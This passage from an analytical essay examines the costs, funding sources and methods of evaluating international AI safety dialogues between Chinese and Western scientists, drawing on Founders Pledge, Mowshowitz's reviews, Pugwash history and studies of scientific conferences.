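Mowshowitz thought the dialogues were "certainly well worth their costs" and that the Forum could use another $250,000 to $2 million. But he marked his recommendation as low confidence and said he wished he had a better idea of what makes such a conference matter.

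### The case for expensive meetings

Founders Pledge argues that seemingly extravagant comforts may make a dialogue better value for money. Some senior people are used to travelling well, or see a good hotel as a sign of respect, and will decline invitations that offer less. Once a few accept, people of similar rank on the other side are more likely to accept too. An impressive setting also makes the event seem authoritative. Comfortable surroundings and long dinners encourage the frank talk that organisers say they rarely hear in formal sessions.

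Whether business class is worth paying for depends on what else is in the budget. The invented meeting would cost $208,000 with business-class tickets and $140,500 with economy tickets at $1,500 each. Business class raises the cost by 48 per cent, so it would have to raise the chance of a useful result by the same proportion, say from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. That is a large increase to expect from better seats. But the funder has to pay the staff either way. With their $450,000 included, business class adds only 11 per cent to the cost, and a chance of 2 per cent has to rise only to about 2.2 per cent. After paying specialists for a year to arrange a meeting, it makes sense for a funder to buy a business-class ticket if the head of a laboratory would not come without one.

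The evidence that comfort has these effects is thin. Founders Pledge got much of it by interviewing organisers and participants, who know these meetings best but also benefit from the comfort. Bengio, Yao and Russell were worried about AI before the first dialogue and would probably have come to a plainer venue. Comfort should matter more for a former minister with ten other invitations, or for a sceptical executive who doesn't expect to learn anything.

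Organisers could test part of the argument by recording whom they invite, what they offer and who declines. Suppose half of invitees normally accept, and business-class travel raises that to 65 per cent. To have a good chance of distinguishing this effect from chance, organisers would need about 170 invitations with the offer and 170 without. Organisers of a thirty-person dialogue send perhaps 60 invitations, so the test would take at least six dialogues. It would probably take more, because participants would compare tickets and organisers would therefore have to make the same offer to everyone at a meeting. No single series could do this quickly, but a funder that supports several organisers, such as Founders Pledge, could ask them all to keep the same records.

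Whether a luxury venue makes participants speak more frankly needs a separate test, because the argument mixes luxury with free time. Participants might talk just as openly in a cheap country house with free evenings as in a grand hotel, and less openly in a grand hotel with a full timetable. An organiser could try both and ask each participant in confidence whether they had heard anything they couldn't have read. If free evenings matter more than the hotel, the money for the hotel should go on an extra day instead.

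### A small field with money left over

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates total philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States at $1 million to $4 million a year. This covers talks on any subject among current, former and likely future officials of rival powers. At Founders Pledge's prices, the money would buy three to forty sessions a year. The $1 million estimate is probably too low for 2025, because Founders Pledge's fund alone granted about $680,000 that year for dialogues between rivals, mostly on AI and nuclear weapons, and it calls itself only one of the largest funders.

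Donors often see a small field as a bargain because the first money into it can go to the best projects. But a field can also be small because few people know how to run a dialogue, or because other funders considered the idea and weren't convinced. The Founders Pledge page that calls this work among the "most underfunded" in its area also invites donations.

The Founders Pledge fund did not support another dialogue in December 2025, but its accounts suggest that it had the money to do so. It granted about $1.68 million that year and still had about $7.46 million in early December. That balance would last almost four and a half years at the 2025 rate, or pay for 24 dialogue sessions at the highest price Founders Pledge quotes.

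Founders Pledge may have unspent money because most of it arrived recently, rather than because it ran out of good ideas. Donors have given the fund about $10.9 million since it began. Three-quarters of that came in 2025, much of it too late in the year to grant carefully before the year ended. Founders Pledge says it will pay out the vast majority in the coming quarters. It also wants to keep some money available so that it can respond quickly to a crisis.

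A dialogue can also have an opportunity cost when the fund has unspent money, because that money could pay for later projects. Suppose the fund has $7.5 million and will find good projects that need $6 million over the next two years. Spending another $200,000 on a dialogue then has no opportunity cost, because $1.5 million would have been left over anyway. If the good projects will need $12 million, the fund will have to turn some down, and the opportunity cost of the dialogue is the best project the $200,000 would otherwise have funded. The fund's accounts show how much money it has but not how many good projects it will find, so they aren't enough to tell which case applies.

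A rejection rate also doesn't show whether money or good applicants are scarcer. In 2025 Founders Pledge and several other funders set up a joint pool for reducing nuclear risk. It received nearly 500 applications and chose 12, for a total of $5.44 million. Money was very scarce if 50 of the rejected projects were excellent, but if most were poor, the pool lacked good applicants. A funder could make this much clearer by publishing how many rejected applicants it would have supported with twice the money.

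The cost also differs by funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders gave money to the Forum in 2024 from a round shared with many other applicants, so a dollar for dialogues mostly meant a dollar less for another applicant that year. Grantees can also hold unspent money. FAR.AI took in $24.3 million in 2024, almost three times what it spent, though some of this may have been for later years.

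### New money from AI companies

Much more money may become available. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company had filed for the listing in June, at a value that could approach $1 trillion. Before the sale, Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei and his six co-founders had committed to giving away 80 per cent of their wealth. Many other employees own shares, and some have said they will give too.

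The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns about 26 per cent of the company. The regional website AI Coachella Valley (2026) valued that stake at roughly $220 billion, based on the price investors paid in March 2026. The foundation's grants are far smaller than its stake, and none of the disclosed grants for AI safety dialogues came from the foundation.

An organiser can't pay a hotel with any of this until several other things have happened:

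| Money | Amount | What has to happen before a charity can spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge by Anthropic's co-founders | 80 per cent of their wealth | They sell or donate shares and choose recipients |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $220 billion on paper | The foundation raises cash and makes a grant |
| Founders Pledge's fund, December 2025 | $7.46 million | Staff find and approve a project |
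| Founders Pledge's grants in 2025 | $1.68 million | Nothing |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round | $63.64 million | The grants are paid |

Donors can take years to complete the first step. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported before the IPO that buyers were struggling to find Anthropic staff willing to sell, because many staff expected the company to become more valuable. Someone who plans to give away most of their shares and expects the price to double has a reason to wait. Companies also usually stop staff from selling for some months after an IPO.

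Donated money can also take a long time to reach a working charity. Mowshowitz expects some of the money from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to go through *donor-advised funds*, which are accounts at a charity. The donor usually gets the tax benefit when the money goes in, and can recommend grants from it much later. The money has to go to charity eventually, but an organiser who reads that a donor has "given" $50 million may find that no working charity has received any of it.

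When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, charities lost some of the grants promised by its founder, who had financed many effective altruist projects. Transformer found that likely recipients of Anthropic money still have this in mind. The Next Web points out that the new fortunes rest on companies with real revenue, while FTX turned out to be insolvent. That is a fair distinction, but a sound company can still lose half its value before its staff sell.

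Dialogues will also have to compete for any money that AI company staff give away. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes philanthropies, including groups that work for wild animals, already talking to potential donors. But dialogues would need only a tiny share. If AI company staff gave away $1 billion a year, 0.4 per cent of it, or $4 million, would match the highest estimate of what philanthropists now spend on all unofficial diplomacy involving the United States.

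The clearest sign so far that actual grants are growing is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which more than tripled between 2024 and 2026. Part of the increase came from Moskovitz, who might have given the money to similar causes through Coefficient Giving anyway. None of the 2026 money went to the Forum, so growth in the field's funding has not yet brought more disclosed money for the Forum's dialogues.

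### Grantmakers' attention

If the money does come, someone will have to decide where it goes, and Founders Pledge names three people on its catastrophic risks team, one of them a research assistant. To spend the December balance within a year, they would have to make grants at about four and a half times the 2025 rate. Christian Ruhl, whose research led to one of the fund's largest grants in 2025, stopped co-leading the fund some time in 2026.

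Reading 500 applications at two hours each takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. Dialogues need more attention than most applications because anyone can claim to know important people. Founders Pledge says that checking such a claim is likely to require extensive networking and conversations with people who know the relevant officials. A grantmaker must do this for a $100,000 dialogue just as for a $5 million laboratory, so the dialogue takes much more attention per dollar.

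Busy grantmakers can save time by giving larger sums to organisers they already trust, which suits the Safe AI Forum better than a newcomer. They can also make multi-year grants, which Founders Pledge favours because participants need repeated meetings to build trust. Packard has funded IDAIS twice, for 12 months each time. A three-year grant would save Packard two decisions and the Forum two applications, but it would give Packard fewer chances to stop if the dialogues were going badly. Founders Pledge suggests making later payments depend on markers of success, but admits it doesn't yet know how to set them.

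### Scientists and organisers

The largest cost missing from a dialogue's budget may be the participants' time. The Shanghai dialogue lasted four days. With two days of travel, thirty participants would give up 180 days, about nine months of one person's work. If their time is worth an average of $3,000 a day, which seems modest for a group that includes leading company researchers, the total is $540,000, more than the flights, hotels and meals combined.

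Not all of this is lost, because scientists at a dialogue also learn about each other's research. But the most famous participants have many other demands on their time. Bengio, for instance, chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence with more than 100 authors, 220 pages and 1,451 references, which came out two months before the London dialogue. A donor can pay for an assistant to help Bengio, but the assistant can't replace him. Organisers could save some of his time by leaving technical details to less famous colleagues and asking him only to settle the main points and sign.

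People who can organise these meetings are scarce too. They need to understand AI and Chinese politics, and professors and officials in both countries have to trust them. Learning this can take a long time. Before he ran the Forum, Fynn Heide studied Chinese data and technology policy at three research organisations and then AI policy at a fourth, according to his profile on a Singapore government website. Organisations also draw on the same small group of people. MATS lists one of its mentors, Yawen Duan, under Concordia AI and describes him as a senior researcher at the Safe AI Forum.

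More money hasn't meant more dialogues so far. The Forum's team held two in 2024, one in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026. Perhaps the Forum preferred to use its larger staff for research and smaller workshops. It may equally have found that eminent scientists won't come more than once a year, or that good organisers take years to train. In either of the last two cases, doubling its budget would not double the number of useful dialogues.

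Funders can increase the supply of organisers, though slowly. MATS pairs junior researchers with mentors, who meet each of them for one or two hours a week. Mentoring takes experienced staff away from the next dialogue, and a trainee may need several years before a former minister will take their call.

### Political goodwill

Dialogues also depend on governments' willingness to allow them. Founders Pledge assumes that Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. If Beijing will let a scientist go to two such meetings a year, a third dialogue can only take that scientist from one of the other two, so it adds no contact between the two countries. An American official who has agreed to hear one briefing may also be reluctant to hear another.

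One organiser can use up goodwill that others need. If a participant leaks an embarrassing remark, or a company says a rival learned its secrets at a dialogue, officials will probably become more suspicious of every series. The Pugwash conferences influenced arms control, yet Founders Pledge recounts that one official in the Reagan administration called them "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". A well-run meeting can build goodwill and make the next invitation easier to accept.

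The new wealth may be hard to use for dialogues. Dialogue statements ask governments to regulate AI companies, and a meeting paid for with Anthropic shares could look like an attempt to write rules for Anthropic's competitors. Chinese officials, who can't easily tell an employee's private gift from company policy, might refuse to send anyone. Founders Pledge argues, in its own favour, that some large funders' money is "too politically constrained, or too closely associated with specific actors". Money that nobody objects to may therefore stay scarce even if overall funding becomes plentiful. Founders Pledge suggests that several funders could share the cost of a dialogue, so that it doesn't seem to belong to any of them.

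### Whether governments or hosts would pay

If somebody else would have paid for a dialogue anyway, a philanthropist's grant does little to change whether it takes place. Governments pay for some meetings of this kind. Singapore's government, for example, ran a conference on AI in April 2025 and listed Heide among the contributors. Founders Pledge addresses its advice on dialogues to both government and private funders.

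Governments are least likely to pay when relations are bad, which is when unofficial talks are most useful. Founders Pledge notes that in some countries it is politically impossible for officials to talk to "the enemy", and that diplomacy in general is underfunded. An American agency that paid for Chinese scientists' hotel rooms would have to defend the expense in Congress. Government funding would also make the meeting more official, and participants might hesitate to try out an idea in front of the government that was paying.

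A neutral government, such as Singapore's or Switzerland's, has fewer of these problems. It could pay without looking like a party to the rivalry, and Beijing might trust it more than an American foundation. But a small country that depends on good relations with both powers may prefer subjects that offend neither. It might host a meeting on testing standards but decline one on how the two powers could inspect each other's data centres.

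Institutes that host dialogues already contribute, and the Venice and Shanghai meetings suggest that they do so willingly. In the invented budget, a generous host could provide the hotel, meals and meeting rooms, worth $106,000. That is half the cost of the event but only 16 per cent of the total including salaries. No host has much reason to pay nine people in Britain and the United States to work all year on meetings that will mostly take place elsewhere.

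Mowshowitz warns funders against making a habit of waiting and paying only for what nobody else will, because it rewards charities for putting their most important work at risk and punishes those that protect it. If funders waited like this, the Forum would do best to let its next dialogue come close to cancellation, and the scientists it had invited would be the first to notice. A funder can avoid creating this incentive by paying the organisers' salaries for several years and letting hosts compete for the meetings.

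## How funders can judge results they cannot see

Funders of AI dialogues eventually have to decide whether to keep paying the organisers' salaries. A donor to a malaria charity can count bed nets, and researchers can count deaths. But the results that matter to the funder of an AI dialogue would happen inside ministries and companies, where funders can't see them, possibly years after the meeting.

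### Why the results stay hidden

The confidentiality that lets people speak freely at a dialogue also hides what the dialogue achieves. A Chinese scientist who persuades a vice-minister has good reasons to keep quiet about it, and so does the vice-minister, who may want to present the idea as his own. Even the organiser may never find out, so a funder who asks only the organiser can miss a real success or believe in one that never happened.

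Delay makes results even harder to judge. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, has a similar difficulty with its own grants and events. Tilli (2025) explains in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that these typically take years to produce measurable results, so the foundation mostly reports its activities. It also surveys its guests. At a summer school, 74 per cent said the event had made them keener on a career in the field, and most participants in a retreat for senior researchers said it had led to new collaborations. An organiser of dialogues could collect similar figures cheaply. They would show whether participants disliked a meeting, but not whether the scientists who enjoyed it later discussed it with officials.

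The Packard Foundation funds IDAIS for 12 months at a time, so it must decide on the next grant long before a government is likely to act on the last dialogue. When a government does act, many people may have influenced it. Mowshowitz had this problem when he assessed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Britain had shifted its regulatory attention towards the most advanced models, but he found it hard to say how much of the shift any one organisation had caused.

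Funders also have very few dialogues to learn from. A drug company can compare thousands of patients who took a pill with thousands who didn't. IDAIS has met five times, with a different agenda each time, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2024 if it hadn't met.

Funders therefore have to rely on what the people who run the meetings tell them. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's own announcement of the Venice meeting, reports Ya-Qin Zhang's remark that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the IDAIS statements, which he called a "critical and credible source of references". The Safe AI Forum was still a FAR.AI project at the time. An official can cite a text in support of a rule he has already drafted, so its use as a reference doesn't show that it changed anything. Since Zhang is also a convener and named no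 regulation that anyone could check, his remark should change a funder's view only a little.

Mowshowitz has no such stake in the dialogues, and he had compared many applications as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He gave the Safe AI Forum a low-confidence endorsement, which by his own account is still high praise. He silently left out organisations he thought were poor choices, so his list has no bad reviews to compare with this one. His endorsement shows that a well-informed outsider found the idea of the dialogues convincing, but he didn't claim to have seen results. He wrote that such conferences "sure seem like they should matter", and that in diplomacy generally, useful work and mere talk often look the same for a long time.

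### Pugwash and the nuclear test ban

The best-known evidence that meetings of scientists can influence rival governments comes from the Pugwash conferences. They began in 1957, when the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In 1995 the conferences and their founder, Joseph Rotblat, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The most famous contribution of the Pugwash conferences was to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. American and Soviet negotiators had been stuck on how to detect cheating, because a secret underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments. The Americans wanted to send inspectors, which the Soviets disliked. Pugwash participants suggested using seismic detectors called "black boxes" instead. Founders Pledge recounts that two senior American officials gave Pugwash credit for a breakthrough: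 Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and Jerome Wiesner, who advised President Kennedy on science. Their praise is stronger evidence than an organiser's would be, because neither man ran the conferences.

But the two governments never used the black boxes. They couldn't agree on the number of inspections, so they settled for a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal (Arms Control Association, 2025). The black boxes were meant to detect underground tests, so the treaty avoided the problem the Pugwash scientists had tried to solve. Founders Pledge thinks the scientists' proposal still helped by getting deadlocked talks moving, which may be true but is a much smaller claim.

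The treaty also had other causes. Official negotiations began in 1955, two years before the first Pugwash meeting, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Nuclear Museum stresses fear of radioactive fallout, which had grown after an American test in 1954 caused the worst radiological disaster in US history. That fear explains rather well why the treaty allowed underground tests, since governments that mainly wanted to keep radioactive dust out of the air could accept them.

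Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists had come to think these defences were dangerous. A rival would build more warheads to overwhelm them, and in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only a weakened reply. Evangelista, the political scientist who studied Pugwash's influence in Moscow, traced how this argument passed from person to person. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Two of the Americans thought those meetings had changed his mind.

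This is good evidence because it shows that an influential man held different opinions before and after the meetings. The evidence is weaker for the Soviet leaders who decided on the treaty. Soviet scientists knew them, but very few records survive of what the scientists told them. The leaders did use the American argument in negotiations, though they might have done so just to make agreement easier. They may also have concluded that the missiles didn't work, in which case they would have lost little by giving them up.

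In a similar case, Henry Kissinger attended a meeting in Prague through Pugwash in 1967, where a Czech contact told him that the Soviets feared an American reconciliation with China. Kissinger later helped bring one about. Founders Pledge doubts that Pugwash was the reason, since Kissinger knew plenty of European history and might have had the idea anyway.

The Pugwash conferences were cheap to run. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) reports that Pugwash's American branch wanted a budget of $50,000 for 1963, or about $410,000 in 2019 prices, and in most years had roughly half that. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, thought the historian Paul Rubinson had made a fairly strong case that the conferences influenced policy. But he doubted that funders could still find such opportunities, because he found it hard to imagine a similarly influential series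 struggling to raise $500,000 a year today. Three funders have disclosed grants to the Safe AI Forum or its dialogues, which supports his point and makes any one grant less likely to decide whether the scientists meet.

Pugwash shows that scientists can carry an argument across a hostile border and into a closed government. But people study Pugwash because they think it worked, so a funder can't use it alone to estimate how often such dialogues succeed. That would also require knowing about the forgotten Cold War meetings.

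Funders' reviews of other nuclear work have the same weakness. Open Philanthropy commissioned a second study from Rubinson, on nuclear nonproliferation and threat reduction, and Coefficient Giving still lists his work on Pugwash among its examples of funders taking calculated risks. Such examples tend to be risks that paid off. Founders Pledge also cites the grants that led to the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons, but it treats those grants as a success for advocacy within one country.

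A foundation evaluating its own nuclear dialogues would have to track the failures as well as the successes. Founders Pledge advised on a $200,000 grant for talks between Americans and Chinese about nuclear weapons, and the best public evidence about the talks is a news report of what the Chinese delegates promised. Outsiders can't tell whether any official in Washington changed a plan as a result. Someone evaluating AI dialogues would have the same problem and fewer retired officials to interview.

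### Conflicts with two kinds of mediator

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) was the first study to compare official and unofficial mediation statistically across a large number of conflicts. Böhmelt found that official mediators tended to be the most effective, because they have more resources and more power to press the parties, but that official and unofficial efforts together could do better than either alone. If unofficial help multiplies the success rate by 1.2, the factor Founders Pledge takes from his work, official mediators who succeed in 40 per cent of conflicts on their own would succeed in 48 per cent.

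A preference for milder disputes could easily produce this factor. Suppose there are 100 mild disputes, of which 60 per cent end in a settlement, and 100 bitter ones, of which 20 per cent do. Suppose also that unofficial mediators have no effect, but join 60 of the mild disputes and 40 of the bitter ones.

| | Mild disputes settled | Bitter disputes settled | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| With unofficial mediators | 36 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 44 of 100 |
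| Without them | 24 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 36 of 100 |

Disputes with unofficial mediators end in a settlement 1.22 times as often, although the mediators did nothing.

Mediated conflicts are not a random sample, and Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model to correct for this. The model first estimates what makes a conflict likely to attract mediation, then accounts for that when estimating what makes mediation work. This helps with why some conflicts get mediators at all, but it is less clear that it can explain why some get both kinds. Founders Pledge mentions several possible reasons, including that organisers pick easy cases where they can show success, and that parties who badly want peace invite more help.

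Funders could learn little about AI dialogues from even a perfect estimate of mediation's effect. A mediator tries to settle an open conflict, and a researcher can see afterwards whether the parties stopped fighting. The United States and China aren't fighting over AI safety, and the scientists at IDAIS are trying to prevent something that has never happened.

### A cancelled conference and a Harvard experiment

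Economists have found cleaner evidence about ordinary scientific meetings, because chance sometimes decides who meets. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start, as a hurricane approached. *Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, used the already published programme to identify who would have met. It compared their later work with that of participants in earlier years, and used another large political science conference that went ahead to account for general trends. The data covered 17,467 academics.

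In a normal year, roughly 15 per cent of participants went on to co-write something with another participant during the period Campos and colleagues examined. The cancellation lowered that figure by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. By a simpler calculation, the field lost 76 pairs of co-authors. The losses were mostly among people from different institutions, who had fewer other chances to meet.

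Campos and colleagues found no clear change in how many papers people published. They estimated a drop of about a hundredth of a paper per person, well within the margin of error. Political scientists who missed the conference may simply have found other co-authors. A funder of dialogues should worry about the same possibility, because a Chinese scientist who misses IDAIS may talk to the same Americans at a technical conference a month later.

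An experiment at Harvard Medical School, described by Campos and colleagues, was an even better test. At an event about a grant competition, the organisers randomly assigned researchers to small brainstorming rooms. Afterwards, researchers were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another. Since nobody chose their room, shared interests can't explain the difference.

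An organiser of dialogues could copy this by drawing lots for working groups or dinner tables, without leaving anybody out. But one dialogue would produce too few collaborations to detect an effect with any confidence, so organisers would have to pool results from many. Thirty participants form 435 pairs, of which only 75 share a group if the participants are split into five groups of six. If 4 per cent of pairs would normally start working together, three of those 75 would do so even if the groups made no difference, and about five would if the Harvard effect held. Even the pooled results would show only whether sharing a group leads to joint work, not whether attending the dialogue does, because everyone in the comparison attended.

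These studies give a funder good reason to believe that meetings create working relationships. But they measured joint papers and grant applications, which researchers want to produce anyway, while a minister may have strong reasons not to do what a dialogue recommends.

Some supporters of dialogues also cite psychological research. A 2006 review pooled studies of contact between groups, such as Black and White students who shared rooms, and found that more contact was associated with less prejudice. The average correlation was −0.215, so differences in contact accounted for under 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge does not base its case on this research. It points out that governments can quarrel over real interests without prejudice, and that nobody knows how changes in a few individuals would change a nation.

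### What the grant is a bet on

With evidence this thin, a funder has to make a bet, and it helps to write the bet down. One way to do it is

**expected value = (p × V) − (q × H)**

Here *p* is how much the grant raises the chance of success, and *V* is what success is worth. *q* is how much the grant raises the chance that something goes badly wrong, and *H* is how bad that would be. The simplest way to compare a dialogue with technical research is to express *V* and *H* as a number of research grants, each costing the same as the dialogue.

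The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a successful dialogue is worth 100 times as much as a research grant of equal cost, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a dialogue does enough harm to cancel the benefit of 50 such grants. Guest and colleagues warned that a dialogue could do more harm than good. One such harm might be a scandal that ended all contact between Chinese and American safety researchers.

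| Rise in the chance of success | Expected benefit, in research grants | Expected value after subtracting harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 1 per cent | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 9.5 |

Leaving harm aside, the dialogue is ten times worse than research if its chance of success is 0.1 per cent and ten times better if the chance is 10 per cent. Sensible people could hold either view, and none of the evidence above would show who is right. Including harm hardly changes the optimist's assessment, but it should lead the pessimist to think the dialogue worse than giving no grant at all.

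The chance of success, p, has to be the difference that the grant makes. If a government has a 29 per cent chance of adopting a rule without the dialogue and a 30 per cent chance with it, p is 1 per cent. A funder who later sees the rule become law can easily make the mistake of remembering p as 30 per cent.

Another mistake is to use one definition of success when estimating V and another when estimating p. If success means preventing a catastrophe, V is enormous but p is tiny. If it means that a regulator adopts a better form for reporting AI incidents, p may be 10 per cent but V is modest. Multiplying the value of preventing a catastrophe by the chance of improving a form will make every dialogue look worth funding.

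Funders also have to count the full cost, including the organisers' salaries. The hypothetical meeting of thirty people cost $208,000 without salaries and $658,000 with them. If success is worth 100 research grants of $208,000 each, a funder who counts only the $208,000 will think the meeting needs a 1 per cent chance of success to match research. But $658,000 would pay for 3.2 of those grants, so the meeting would need a 3.2 per cent chance.

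Funders can correct these guesses only very slowly through experience. Suppose each of the five IDAIS meetings had a 10 per cent chance of success, and a funder could somehow recognise every success. The funder would still have a 59 per cent chance of seeing none (0.9⁵), so the optimist could reasonably carry on after five failures.

### Three tests before the grant

A funder can do better by judging the steps that must come before success. Founders Pledge looks at the issue, the organiser's convening power, and policy transfer.

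Founders Pledge advises funders to judge the issue a dialogue addresses by the standards they would apply to the same subject elsewhere. A funder who wouldn't pay for research on a minor risk shouldn't pay for a dialogue about it either. Founders Pledge had met people who thought that talking mattered more than the topic. It accepts that this may be partly true for building trust, but not for the other ways a dialogue can have influence.

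*Convening power* is the ability to get the right people to attend. Founders Pledge recommends organisers who have held high-level meetings before and already know people in government. A list of participants helps but can mislead, since a famous scientist may have less influence on officials than an obscure adviser who sees a minister every week. The funder could ask which participants have briefed an official in the past year and check a few of the answers.

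To judge policy transfer, the funder can ask how ideas will get from the meeting to a government. Good answers include trips to the capital, private briefings and round tables with officials. Founders Pledge advises against funding dialogues that have no connection to policymaking. The funder can also ask afterwards how many officials requested a second briefing. Most officials will accept a first briefing out of politeness, but a request for another suggests that the first was useful.

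IDAIS does very well on famous participants and, for anyone who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, on the issue. Policy transfer is harder to judge because much of it depends on what each participant chooses to do at home. The three tests multiply, so if nothing reaches a government, the dialogue will have no effect on that government, however good the issue and participants are.

All three tests also measure promise rather than results. An organiser could pass them every year for a decade without influencing anyone's decisions, so a funder needs a way to find out what happened later.

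### Predictions written down beforehand

People are good at explaining, after the event, why they expected it. A funder can guard against this by writing predictions before the money goes out, with dates and probabilities. For a dialogue they might be:

- At least ten participants will brief an official within three months: 80 per cent.
- An official who didn't attend will ask the organisers for advice within a year: 40 per cent.
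- A government document will adopt a definition from the statement within two years: 5 per cent.

A common way to score such predictions is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first prediction scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if ten participants do brief officials and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

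A funder can learn almost nothing about anyone's judgement from three predictions. But a funder with 20 grants and five predictions for each has 100, which is enough to check whether the things it calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. The organiser shouldn't be the only person making predictions, because he can look successful by predicting very little. An outsider with no stake in the grant could write a second set.

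The most important prediction, how much a dialogue changes the chance that a rule is adopted, can't be scored this way. A forecaster might give the rule a 6 per cent chance if the dialogue takes place and 5 per cent if it doesn't, but only one of those will happen. A funder with more good proposals than money could choose among them by lottery, then compare the funded and unfunded groups. This would take years, and eminent scientists might dislike having their meeting depend on a lottery.

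Participants can make predictions too. The scientists in London made a one-year forecast about cyberattacks by non-state actors, so it should be fairly clear by the spring of 2027 whether they were right. The result will test their knowledge of AI rather than the dialogue's influence, but ministers have more reason to listen to people whose last warning came true.

### Following an idea through documents

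Evangelista's work on anti-ballistic missiles is a model of how to trace an idea. An investigator could do the same for an AI dialogue:

1. Choose a proposal from the dialogue that is unusual enough to recognise. "AI should be safe" is useless. The first IDAIS statement's demand that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety is much better, because the number is distinctive.
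2. Look for its earliest appearance anywhere, including in participants' own papers. If they had already published it, officials could have found it without the dialogue.
3. Search later government drafts, speeches and regulations for the same wording or number.
4. Find out who could have carried it from one to the other, and when they met.
5. Look for rival explanations, such as a scandal or a charity's campaign.

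Dates can quickly disprove a claim that an official draft took an idea from a dialogue. If the idea was in the draft before the dialogue met, it came from somewhere else, though the dialogue may have helped it survive later revisions. Proving influence is harder. For example, documents alone can't show whether the first IDAIS meeting influenced the Chinese standards that resembled the Beijing red lines.

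Tracing also favours dialogues that publish, since a private meeting leaves no text to search. It works better for ideas a government adopts than for ones it drops. If a dialogue persuaded a ministry not to build something dangerous, there might be no document to find. Organisers could help by keeping dated notes of new proposals, without names, and letting an evaluator read them in confidence a few years later.

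### Interviews with people outside the meeting

People remember some of what documents leave out. When Mowshowitz assessed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, he asked a contact with experience in the British government about it. The contact was a fan of the think tank and pointed to specific things it had helped with. Mowshowitz trusted this person but didn't name them, so his readers can't judge how independent the opinion was.

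If an interviewer asks an official whether IDAIS was useful, the official will probably say yes, because that is easy and pleases the interviewer. It would be better to ask where he first heard about a particular idea and who argued for and against it, and to mention IDAIS only at the end. If he brings it up himself, that is fairly strong evidence that it mattered. The interviewer should also speak to officials who never met a participant, and to someone who opposed the policy and won't want to flatter its supporters.

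Interviews have produced information that no document would have revealed. A former policymaker told Founders Pledge that unofficial dialogues carried the Chinese military's fears to the Pentagon in 2020. Other reports describe those fears and General Milley's call, but this interview is the only source for the dialogues' role. Interviewing in China would be harder, because an official might get into serious trouble for telling a foreign evaluator how his ministry reaches decisions. An evaluator will therefore hear much more about Washington and London than about Beijing, where some of the most valuable effects of a dialogue are supposed to occur.

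### Hits-based giving and its critics

A funder may use all these methods and still find that most dialogues achieved nothing visible. Supporters of *hits-based giving* accept this, making many grants that will probably fail because they expect a few large successes to make up for the failures. Open Philanthropy adopted the phrase for its own approach, which resembles that of investors who back a hundred start-ups in the hope that one will become very large. Pugwash is the kind of success they have in mind. If one cheap series of meetings did help to bring about an arms control treaty, it could justify funding many others that achieved nothing.

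Suppose funders pay for 100 dialogues at $200,000 each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a great success. On average, they would get one success for their $20 million, but there is a 37 per cent chance that they would get none. If the real chance is 0.1 per cent, they would get none 90 per cent of the time. So if all 100 dialogues failed, funders couldn't be sure whether they had been unlucky or had overestimated the chance of success. At $4 million a year, the highest estimate of what philanthropists now spend on unofficial diplomacy involving the United States, paying for 100 dialogues would take five years.

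Critics object that hits-based giving can excuse any run of failures. A grantmaker whose projects have all failed can say that he expected most of them to fail and that the hit is still to come. This objection is serious for dialogues, because a funder may not be able to recognise a hit when it happens.

They also object to the estimates themselves. Nobody has much practice at telling a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance, and choosing between proposals makes the errors worse. If a grantmaker reads 20 proposals, each with a true chance of 1 per cent, and his guesses range from a third of the truth to three times it, he will fund the ones he rated at 3 per cent. Those are the ones he overestimated most, so he will be disappointed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is especially prone to this error, because one enthusiastic recommender can get a dialogue funded. A funder can partly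 correct for it by getting several independent estimates and moving the highest ones towards the average.

Mowshowitz thinks funders should reward people who have already done exceptional work, and shouldn't make them prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. This suits a researcher whose results anyone can read. For dialogues, it could reward organisers for good publicity unless the funder has first done the interviews and traced the ideas.

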